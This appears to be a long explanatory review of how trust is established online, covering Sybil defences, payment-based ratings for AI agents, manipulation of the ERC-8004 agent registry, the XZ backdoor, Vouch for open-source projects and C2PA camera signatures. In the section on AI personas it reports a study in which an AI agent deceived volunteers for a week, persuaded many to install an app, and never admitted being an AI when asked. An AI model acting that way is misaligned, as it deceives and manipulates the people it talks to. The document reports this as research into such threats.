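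A success rate of 10% is not hard to reach, since many users of social networks accept requests from strangers. These defences are also designed to find a separate region of fake accounts, which real attackers have not always built. On the Chinese network RenRen, most fakes befriended real users and seldom one another. Alvisi and colleagues found the most advanced defences ineffective against such crude attacks unless simple checks had first removed the obvious fakes.

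One proposal is to stop trying to classify every account as real or fake, and instead give each user a ranked list of trustworthy accounts nearby in the network, as long as the user needs. Connections within a community are dense enough for this method to work, but it gives a user little help with a stranger in a distant part of the network.

### Payments as vouchers

Friendships are weak evidence partly because accepting a friend is free, whereas a payment costs money. AI agents now make many small payments. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. Over 157 days and across 16 blockchains, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of only $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

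Anduin uses these records to rate providers that a buyer has not yet tried. It traces routes from the buyer to a provider they have used, then to another buyer who has used that provider, and then to a new provider that the second buyer has paid. The amounts paid set the capacities along each route.

Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the score. Suppose Nadia's agent has paid a translation service $4. One co-user has paid that service and a new provider $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

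- The maximum-flow rating is 4, because everything has to pass through Nadia's $4.
- The summed rating calculates each co-user's flow separately and adds them up, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies Nadia's capacity by the number of co-users who have paid both providers, here two, and lets them share it. The limit rises to 8, and so does the score.

An attacker can create fake buyers and have them pay a fake provider. This costs only transaction fees, because the attacker keeps the money. To count as co-users, however, the fake buyers must also pay a provider that Nadia already uses, and the attacker does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way cannot raise a fake provider's score above m under any of the three ratings, no matter how many identities they create.

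They tested the ratings on the 813 buyers who, in the 30 days after a cutoff date, paid an established provider they had never used before. They measured how often a rating ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to place a fake provider first, or in the top 25, on all 813 lists. The table gives the results when the capacities are dollar amounts plus fees.

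| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

With a different weighting that reduces the effect of large payments, the amplified rating put the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues contrast this with 3.7% for a simple count of buyers, but counting co-users, a standard recommendation method, achieved 23.2%, a difference of only about three buyers out of 813. Plain maximum flow, the rating with the strictest limit, predicted poorly because it produced ties for 78% of buyers.

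Anduin's advantage over counting co-users is that attacks cost more. Taking first place on every buyer's list costs an attacker 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in total, compared with 0.9% if the rating counts co-users. That is 23 times as much, but the sums are small. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291. The attack pays for itself if it diverts more than about 2% of that buyer's spending. Anduin also calculates each provider's score separately, so an attacker can use the same money to raise many fake providers at once for little more than the extra fees. Stannat and colleagues identified this problem in scores based on maximum flow.

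The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by selling the buyer one genuine, cheap service. Fake buyers could then pay that service and get the money back, so becoming a co-user would cost only fees. Under plain maximum flow, the score could not exceed what the buyer had paid the attacker's service. The amplified rating has no such ceiling, because each additional fake co-user multiplies the capacity. It had the highest attack cost in the test, but it is the most exposed version if the assumption fails.

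The test also measures what buyers chose next, not necessarily what served them well. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90 days before the cutoff, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, so the 813 are an unusually active group. A new buyer gets no ratings, and Ramji and colleagues suggest starting such buyers on a curated list. All four authors did the work at Circle, the company behind USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most x402 payments. Circle has a commercial interest in showing that payment records are useful.

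### Limiting the loss

Anduin helps an agent choose a provider but doesn't limit what the agent then pays. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sets such a limit, partly because existing ratings of AI agents are so cheap to manipulate. Each trust link has a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if the paths from buyer to provider have enough free capacity. The payment reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it while the buyer's report on the result is pending. A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link between buyer and provider, worth the amount of the payment. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer doesn't report, the capacity is freed but no link is added.

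Each payment reserves the capacity it uses, so the limit applies to all the fakes together. If the attack edges can carry $10 in total, honest agents can have at most $10 at risk with fake providers at any moment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the attack edges. Under policies that counted good reports or added up their value, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

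AgentValve also uses an entry fee. A new provider can buy its first link from a trust anchor, which the design assumes to be honest, for a fee equal to the link's capacity. An attacker who wants to put another $10 of other people's money at risk in this way must first pay $10.

A malicious buyer can abuse the same mechanism by paying an honest provider through a chain of honest agents and then filing a false bad report, which destroys capacity on every link in the chain. Zhang and colleagues prove that if paths can have at most H links, the capacity lost between honest agents is at most H − 1 times what malicious buyers have paid to honest ones. Lowering H therefore limits the damage, but it also blocks legitimate payments that need longer paths.

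In a test on a network built from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, the links had too little capacity for 44% of payments, whatever the path limits. Half of the payments succeeded when each could use up to eight paths of up to ten links. With the same limits, every payment succeeded on an artificial network of 8,192 accounts, each with six outgoing links. AgentValve would therefore be least useful in a new market, where most agents have few established partners.

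The $10 limit applies only at a single moment, so losses can add up over time. Zhang and colleagues note that a buyer may not recognise bad work before the reporting deadline. The capacity then becomes free again, and the same fake provider can take another $10. A provider can also enlarge the attack edges by earning good reports on small jobs, then cheat on a large one.

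## What happens when AI agents can produce the vouchers?

Even a provider that plans to cheat on a large job has to do small ones well first. Most ways of tricking honest people into vouching take similar effort. Opening an account was easy long before generative AI, but somebody then had to behave like a good colleague, customer or friend for long enough to win an endorsement. Language models can reduce that effort because they can write the messages and increasingly do the work. Sybil defences that limit the number of fake accounts per attack edge (a link between an honest person and a fake account) then give less protection, because an attacker can create more attack edges.

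Organised fraud gives an idea of how the cost of faking an identity compares with the cost of winning someone's trust. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In these scams, workers befriend strangers online for weeks before colleagues steer them into fake investments. The identity documents behind a social media profile cost $70 to $100. Conversation cost far more. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, almost entirely by text.

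All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, although that comparison depends on 2024 and 2025 prices.

### The developer nobody had met

The attack on the compression tool XZ began before AI agents could do this kind of work. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts on October 29, 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a harmless first patch. More patches followed that seem fine even in retrospect. The Intercept (2024) describes the project as understaffed, with Lasse Collin as its only core maintainer.

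From April 2022, accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and by the end of June he was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. By December 30, Tan could change the code directly.

Tan took 14 months to get that access, then published ordinary releases for most of the next 14 months before adding a backdoor on February 23, 2024. It would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it a month later, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

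Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* describes Jia Tan as almost certainly a false name, more likely used by a group than an individual. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Cox reasonably infers that they were probably fakes created to help Tan.

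The suspected fakes needed only a few emails each, but the Tan persona needed more than two years of competent programming and correspondence. An AI agent could now do much of that work. Each persona would still take as long to establish, but one operator could run many at once. Soon after the XZ attack, two open-source foundations warned of similar takeover attempts on JavaScript projects, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*.

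AI agents have begun to seek this kind of standing openly. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an email that Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received from an agent using the name Kai Gritun. The agent disclosed that it was an AI, offered to contribute code, and cited at least six accepted changes to another project. The security company Socket, where Lawson works, warned that agents submitting huge numbers of changes could prepare the way for future attacks. But an honest agent would also cite its accepted changes, so the list cannot show whether this agent was honest.

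### Do people believe AI personas?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI persona could win people's trust. Twenty-two volunteers chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know that one partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent's software broke up long messages, added typos, delayed its replies and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

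By the end, the volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human one on a combined questionnaire score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). They also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI partner's request, and about four (18%) with the human partner's.

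The apps may explain part of the gap in installations, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with a different pretext. The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. And installing an app is less risky than sending money or giving someone control of a software project. Still, the experiment shows that 2025 models could keep up a persona for a week and win at least as much trust as trained amateurs.

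Some volunteers became suspicious but accepted simple excuses, such as forgetfulness. Asking directly didn't help either. Gressel and colleagues gave the persona's instructions to three commercial models and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. Newer models may disclose this more often, but the attacker chooses which model to use.

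A product review is a voucher that requires no relationship. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. They told it to vary the length, punctuate informally and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews, as they had found in real reviews. They recruited 300 people in the UK to say which reviews were real.

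The participants correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If they were equally accurate on real and fake reviews, a reader's judgment that a review is real would have a likelihood ratio of 0.508 / 0.492, or about 1.03, which would barely change the odds that it is real. In fact, people were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at spotting fake negative ones. Language models did no better and tended to accept reviews as real.

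Some of the 25 "real" reviews may have been fake too. Meng and colleagues cite a UK government estimate that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping sites is likely to be fake. But a few mislabelled reviews could not hide much skill at telling real reviews from fake ones, and it is hard to avoid the paper's conclusion that review sites need trustworthy evidence that the reviewer bought the product.

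### Ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. A reputation registry lets anyone rate the agent except its owner and authorised operators. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May.

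For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to May 13, 2026, along with the linked files, transaction costs and related payments. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

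To find Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. If wallet B got its first money from wallet A, and wallet C got its first money from B, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains if the same address had funded them, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left.

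| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

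Two wallets with the same funder may belong to different people. The rule ignores money from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but an exchange may pay its customers from an ordinary wallet. Two strangers who withdrew money from it would look connected. Because the rule ignores contract money, it can also miss wallets that one person does control. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

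The reviewers' behaviour supports the flags in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three in four of these gave a score of exactly 70. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

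Changing a score is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and most agents have few ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of ratings of 100 needed to lift the average to a target T is

k = n(T − m) / (100 − T), rounded up.

An agent with three ratings that average 87 needs one new rating of 100 to raise its average to at least 90 (3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9, rounded up to 1). One rating is also enough for the median agent on each of the three chains, and the attacker pays only the transaction fee.

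The registry does not limit scores to between 0 and 100. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median and capping the values, which would prevent this. But neither change would fix the scores of the 86.8% of rated agents on Base whose ratings all came from flagged reviewers.

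Proof of payment could in principle tie a rating to a real customer. Reviewers can attach it, but the registry doesn't require or check it, and at most 0.6% of the ratings on any of the three chains included it. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments directly. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of transfer that x402, the payment protocol behind Anduin's data, uses for payments in USDC.

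Even a genuine proof may be weak evidence about the agent. Of the 669 Base ratings with an x402 payment reference, 668 pointed to deposits into a single shared escrow account, which holds customers' money until a job is finished. These deposits do not record which agent the money is for. Anduin starts from the payments, so it does not rely on reviewers' declarations.

The coordinated wallets are not evidence that language models wrote the reviews. An ERC-8004 rating is a number with a couple of optional labels and perhaps a link, so a short script can submit thousands. The registry did not require reviewers to show the patient, credible conduct that AI makes easier, so it would have been just as easy to manipulate without AI.

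The specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating the reviewers did not yet exist. The sums at stake were small. Among the Base agents to which the researchers could attribute any payments, the median had received $0.70, though that is 259 times the cost of an attack. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

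Registrations have continued to grow. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026, but found that economic activity remained limited.

### Open source returns to explicit vouching

Open-source maintainers now receive work that takes little effort to submit but still takes effort to check. Geerling (2026) reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that the useful share of security reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, fell from 15% to 5%. At that rate, its maintainers have to read about 20 reports to find a useful one, compared with about seven before. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026.

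Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the infrastructure tool Terraform and the terminal program Ghostty, first asked Ghostty contributors to disclose when they had used AI. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that within weeks about half of all pull requests (proposed code changes) disclosed AI use. In February 2026 he released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people someone has vouched for. In his launch post on hackers.pub, he argued that AI had removed the "natural barrier to entry" that once let projects trust strangers by default.

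According to the tool's README, which ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) reproduces, a project keeps a text file with one account name per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced the account, and a reason can follow. When someone opens a pull request, a script checks whether their account is vouched, denounced or unknown. The project decides what happens next, and can have the script automatically close requests from unknown accounts.

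Maintainers add people by writing "vouch" in a comment. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* says that only people with write access can do this, though the default settings in Vouch's README also allow people who sort incoming issues to do it. Newly vouched contributors cannot vouch for others, so an attacker who gets fake accounts accepted cannot use them to admit more.

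A Vouch entry means much less than a PGP signature. It allows an account to submit work but doesn't establish who owns the account, and a maintainer still has to review the code before merging it. The README describes the system as experimental and lists only Ghostty as a user. Eleven days after Hashimoto created the repository, 3,024 GitHub accounts had starred it, which shows interest. The README gives no figures for how much bad work Vouch has stopped or how much good work it has turned away.

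Projects can also read one another's lists and automatically accept anyone another project has accepted. Zimmermann warned PGP users against passing trust along in this way. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan had a good record on XZ, and any project that automatically accepted the people Collin trusted would have accepted Tan too. Denunciations can also spread, so one project's mistake could shut an honest contributor out of several others.

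rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, goes a step further with Vouchbook, which gathers the public lists into a single score for each user. Vouchers from projects with more GitHub stars count for more, and the plan is for projects to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Stars are free for any account to give. Unless Vouchbook screens them, an attacker could use fake accounts to promote a fake project and then have that project vouch for a fake contributor.

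### What happens to newcomers?

A rule that closes strangers' pull requests is hardest on people who are new to open source, since nobody can vouch for them yet. It may also hurt the project. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of open-source policies on AI, points out that reviewing people's work helps develop future maintainers. The study also found 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions entirely, partly to protect code quality.

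Hashimoto answers that getting vouched should be easy. On his own projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. A sincere beginner can do this easily, but so can a language model, which could write a different introduction for each of a thousand accounts. Vouch may therefore work well against careless contributors who don't introduce themselves, but it offers little protection against someone who automates the introductions. A stricter test would keep out more of these attackers, but also more beginners.

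Without a filter, though, newcomers don't necessarily get patient reviews. Hashimoto told SpecStory about a contributor who left Ghostty after harsh feedback on a poor pull request, and said he would have been more patient ten years earlier. In a post hosted by Openwall (2026), another maintainer described rejecting an appeal that called reviewing newcomers' code a moral duty, because the maintainer was a volunteer with no free time left.

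It is also becoming harder to judge a contribution by who sent it. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that a trusted developer may submit code written largely by AI, while a stranger may have carefully checked everything an agent produced. It recommends asking for evidence about each change as well as considering who sent it, with stricter requirements where mistakes would be harder to catch.

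Tests and explanations can help a reviewer, but a dishonest contributor can supply those too. Tan hid the XZ backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data. When the first version caused errors that might have exposed it, Tan replaced the files and explained that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

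## What does a camera's signature prove about a picture?

Collin and the other reviewers had only Tan's word about the purpose of the XZ test files. Camera makers have added digital signatures so that viewers don't have to take a photographer's word for how a picture was made. Most of these makers now use C2PA's Content Credentials. How much such a signature proves depends largely on what happens to the picture before the camera signs it and after it leaves the camera.

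### From the sensor to the validator

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge with a Google Pixel 10, which signs every photo from its own camera app. The image sensor measures the light from the bridge and sends the measurements to a processor. Most devices neither encrypt nor authenticate this connection, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), and hardware that can feed in a different signal is on sale. Unless the phone's maker has secured the connection, a viewer has to trust that the data came from the phone's own sensor.

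The phone's software then turns the measurements into a finished JPEG file. In sample data that Bray (2025) presented, Pixel 10 photos made without generative AI carry the label "computationalCapture", which means software contributed to the image. The viewer assumes that this processing changed nothing important in the scene.

Next, the app builds a manifest, which is C2PA's term for the signed record attached to a file. The manifest contains assertions, such as how the image was made, and a hash of the file. The hash has to skip some bytes, which C2PA calls the exclusion range. These include the manifest's own bytes, because the manifest sits inside the file. If anyone later alters the assertions or the hashed bytes, the check fails, but the viewer still has to assume that the assertions were true originally.

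The private key that signs a photo is in the phone's security chip. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google issues a certificate for the key only after checking an attestation from the phone. The attestation shows that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android, and that the chip created the key. It also shows how recent the phone's security patches are and which app asked for the key. Each key signs only one photo, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys.

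Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that any claim still depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. The chip protects the key, but it cannot check which picture the hash it signs came from. Some older cameras did not protect the key. Jang notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from Canon and Nikon firmware, which compromised both companies' earlier authentication systems.

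Certificates expire, so a validator also needs evidence that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was valid. This usually comes from a timestamping authority, a server that signs the current time together with a hash. The Pixel 10 can produce timestamps offline, using a clock the user cannot change. The viewer has to trust that clock, and not every validator does. The timestamp in Bray's Pixel 10 sample, for example, appears as "untrusted".

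If the photographer crops and brightens the picture, the file no longer matches the camera's hash. Editing software that supports C2PA adds a second manifest describing the changes, and signs the new file with its own key. Bray shows a Leica photo edited in Adobe Lightroom, with manifest entries for exposure, sharpness and a crop. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but a viewer without the original picture has to assume that the editing software recorded every change correctly.

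Finally, a validator recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and follows the certificates to C2PA's trust list. The list held only 26 certificates when the engineer Goedecke described it. Viewers rely on the authorities on the list to issue certificates properly, and on camera and software makers to keep their keys secure.

These checks work only if the manifest is still there, and C2PA doesn't prevent someone from removing the entire manifest. An Android Authority reviewer easily removed credentials from Pixel 10 pictures, but basic attempts to fake them failed. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake.

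### Pixels from somewhere else

Ordinary software can sign pictures too, for example when someone exports a file from an editing program. Jang points out that such a signature shows only that the program received certain pixels and signed them. If the pixels are fake, the signature is still valid, and people may take the picture as true.

A software signature can still be useful if the viewer trusts the signer. When a newspaper signs a picture on publication, it vouches for the picture, and the signature is as reliable as the newspaper's checks. A camera's signature is supposed to be evidence of a physical event no matter who owns the camera, so the maker has to protect the whole path from the sensor to the signing key.

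In Jang's proposed design, the sensor and the processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then adds a code to each frame that lets the processor detect any change, and a number that prevents anyone from reusing an old frame. Processing and signing take place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor isolated from the main operating system. *State of the Art* (Schonauer, 2026) summarises a proposal from researchers at ETH Zurich to have the sensor chip itself sign the image. That would leave less to attack, but the finished JPEG has different bytes from the sensor's data, so a viewer would need separate evidence about the processing in between.

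Neither design can stop someone from photographing a screen. If a forger displays an AI-generated bridge on a monitor and takes a picture of it, light reached the sensor, nobody altered the data, and the key is genuine. Every detail in the manifest can be accurate, but a viewer would be wrong to infer that the scene existed because a camera recorded it. Cryptography cannot correct this mistake because it only protects data that the sensor has already measured.

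Depth information can help distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen, because the points on a face or a street are at many different distances, while those on a flat screen all lie in one plane. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records this information at the moment of capture to make that check. As of December 2026, it supports still images but not video.

The check works best on nearby subjects. When a device estimates depth by comparing two slightly different viewpoints, the error grows with the square of the distance. An error of 1 cm at 2 metres grows to 100 metres when the subject is 200 metres away, which is too large to show that a distant bridge is solid. Measured distance would still be a clue, since a person photographing a monitor usually has to stand close to it. But the subject of a genuine photograph can also be flat, such as a painting or document,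 and a staged scene or scale model has real depth.

Location and motion readings could add evidence, because a forger would have to make them match the scene. They help only if the device protects them as securely as it protects the pixels.

### The Nikon Z6 III signs an AI-generated picture

A camera can also sign fake pixels without anyone photographing a screen or tampering with its hardware. Firmware 2.00 for the Nikon Z6 III, released on August 27, 2025, let users load a certificate and sign their pictures. Nikon called the feature a beta, and eight days after the release it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

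The problem was the multiple-exposure feature, which can combine a new shot with an existing file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Horshack's camera accepted a file from a second camera that had no certificate, and then signed the combined picture. Later in September, he got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, not a photograph of the image on a screen.

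Horshack exploited the false assumption that every pixel in a signed picture came from that camera's own sensor, without breaking the cryptography. Better protection for the key would not have helped, and a TEE running the same multiple-exposure feature would have signed the same picture. The likely repair is simple. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* suggests refusing to authenticate multiple exposures that start from an unauthenticated file, while Horshack suggested not signing multiple exposures at all.

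The signatures that already existed were harder to deal with. Nikon had suspended the service by September 5, when Nikon Rumors published *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, in which Nikon warned that credentials on pictures already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This applied to honest photographers' pictures as well as Horshack's.

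Cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures after the suspension. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The available validation tools also did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced the check, his fake pictures failed it. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used tool, to make the check automatic.

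The service still appears to be suspended as of early December 2026. Nikon promised to use the Nikon Imaging Cloud website to announce the service's return, but the photography press has reported no such announcement.

### Five security goals

The pug picture also appears in the most thorough outside criticism of C2PA, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined C2PA's specifications, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They also used formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking whether a protocol guarantees what it should. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA meets none of five security goals, two taken from its own specifications and three that the researchers consider essential for any such system.

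| Goal | Set by | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA | Validators may accept a key that its issuer has revoked |
| Validators detect changes to the protected bytes | C2PA | A forger with such a key can sign an altered file |
| Camera and validator agree on the timestamp | Golaszewski and colleagues | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
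| Validators agree with one another | Golaszewski and colleagues | Tools give opposite verdicts on the same file |
| Validators detect a change to any byte | Golaszewski and colleagues | The exclusion range is unprotected |

Whether C2PA meets its own two goals depends largely on revocation. As long as the key is secure, an edit to the protected bytes still makes the check fail. But C2PA makes checking whether a key has been revoked optional. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still accepted the pug picture after Nikon had revoked the certificate. They date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported in September that forced checks were already rejecting Horshack's pictures.

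C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. It allows validators to ask the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, but forbids them from downloading a list of all revoked certificates. A query reveals which certificate somebody is checking, and on a Pixel 10 each certificate belongs to a single photo. Downloading a list would reveal much less, so Golaszewski and colleagues recommend allowing it.

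An attacker can replace a signed picture's timestamp because it is added after the camera signs the picture. The timestamp covers the camera's signature, but nothing in the data the camera signed refers to the timestamp. Validators display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamping authority certifies only the current time, so the replacement can make a signature look newer but not older. An attacker could therefore present a picture of last month's bridge collapse as today's, unless the manifest also contains a signed date that the viewer checks.

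The Pixel 10 Pro puts GPS coordinates in the exclusion range so that a photographer can remove them later without breaking the signature. The researchers changed the coordinates in a signed picture, and a certified validator failed to detect the change and displayed the false location. They suggest using additional signatures to let photographers remove the data without leaving it open to alteration.

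Validation tools can also disagree. Adobe's tool rated the pug picture valid and another certified tool, Verifieddit, rated it invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A viewer would have no good way to choose between them. Results can also change over time. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This matters for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

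Certification does little to prevent these problems. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it is based largely on what companies report about their own products, and nobody examines the source code. They advise against relying on C2PA for now in journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

C2PA does not appear to have answered the study point by point. Before the study, C2PA (2025) published a general disclaimer that credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is true. That disclaimer does not address replaceable timestamps or revoked keys, which affect the record of origin itself.

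Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, have since adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA's summary of version 2.3 lists support for live video and more detail about edits. Version 2.3 also lets makers obtain certificates that reflect how secure a device is when it signs offline. This helps viewers judge cameras, but Golaszewski and colleagues had objected that certification set no security requirements for validators.

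### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Some AI companies mark generated images with a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels. The watermark can survive when somebody deletes the manifest. But validators check manifests and watermarks separately, so a file can pass both checks even if its manifest and watermark contradict each other.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues deliberately produced such files. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, watermarked them as synthetic, and signed them with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. The manifest left out the field that would have disclosed the use of AI. C2PA does not require that field, so the manifest was valid but misleading.

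The researchers then tested the simple remedy of reading both signals and comparing them. This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including watermarked pictures that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The result shows that the comparison is easy when the watermark is known. The researchers had inserted a particular 256-bit message and counted it as present if at least 75% of the bits matched, which would almost never happen by chance. If a generator adds no watermark, or an attacker removes it, there is nothing to compare.

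The experiment used a self-signed certificate, which a validator that requires C2PA's trust list would not have recognised. To fool such a validator, a real forger would also need access to a signing tool with a listed certificate. When the signals conflict, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong, because attackers can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), calls tricks of this kind reversal attacks because they make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. It recommends linking the two methods more closely. A secure system would sign the manifest and put an identifier for it in a watermark. If a website strips the manifest, a validator can read the identifier and retrieve a stored copy. The watermark would then support the manifest's information about the picture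 rather than provide separate information.

Young and colleagues also advise validation services to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. That would reduce false reassurance but leave many genuine pictures unlabeled, and they warn that people may wrongly discredit those pictures. They consider high confidence unattainable on conventional offline cameras and call for secure enclaves, which are protected areas in the hardware. They also want certificates to show how secure each device is, and trust lists to change after incidents. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so these recommendations come from a supporter of the standard. Young and colleagues agree with its critics that a valid signature from a weak device should not look the same to viewers as one from a secure device.

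### Proving an edit without revealing the original

Even a perfectly secure camera cannot sign a crop that a newspaper makes later. C2PA relies on the editing software to record such changes accurately. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that dependence. It proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer applied the idea to photographs in *PhotoProof* (2016).

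Suppose the newspaper publishes a picture y, cropped from an original x that it wants to keep private. It has to prove that it knows an x and a signature s such that

- s is a valid signature on the hash of x under the camera's public key, and
- y = f(x), where f is an edit on an agreed list.

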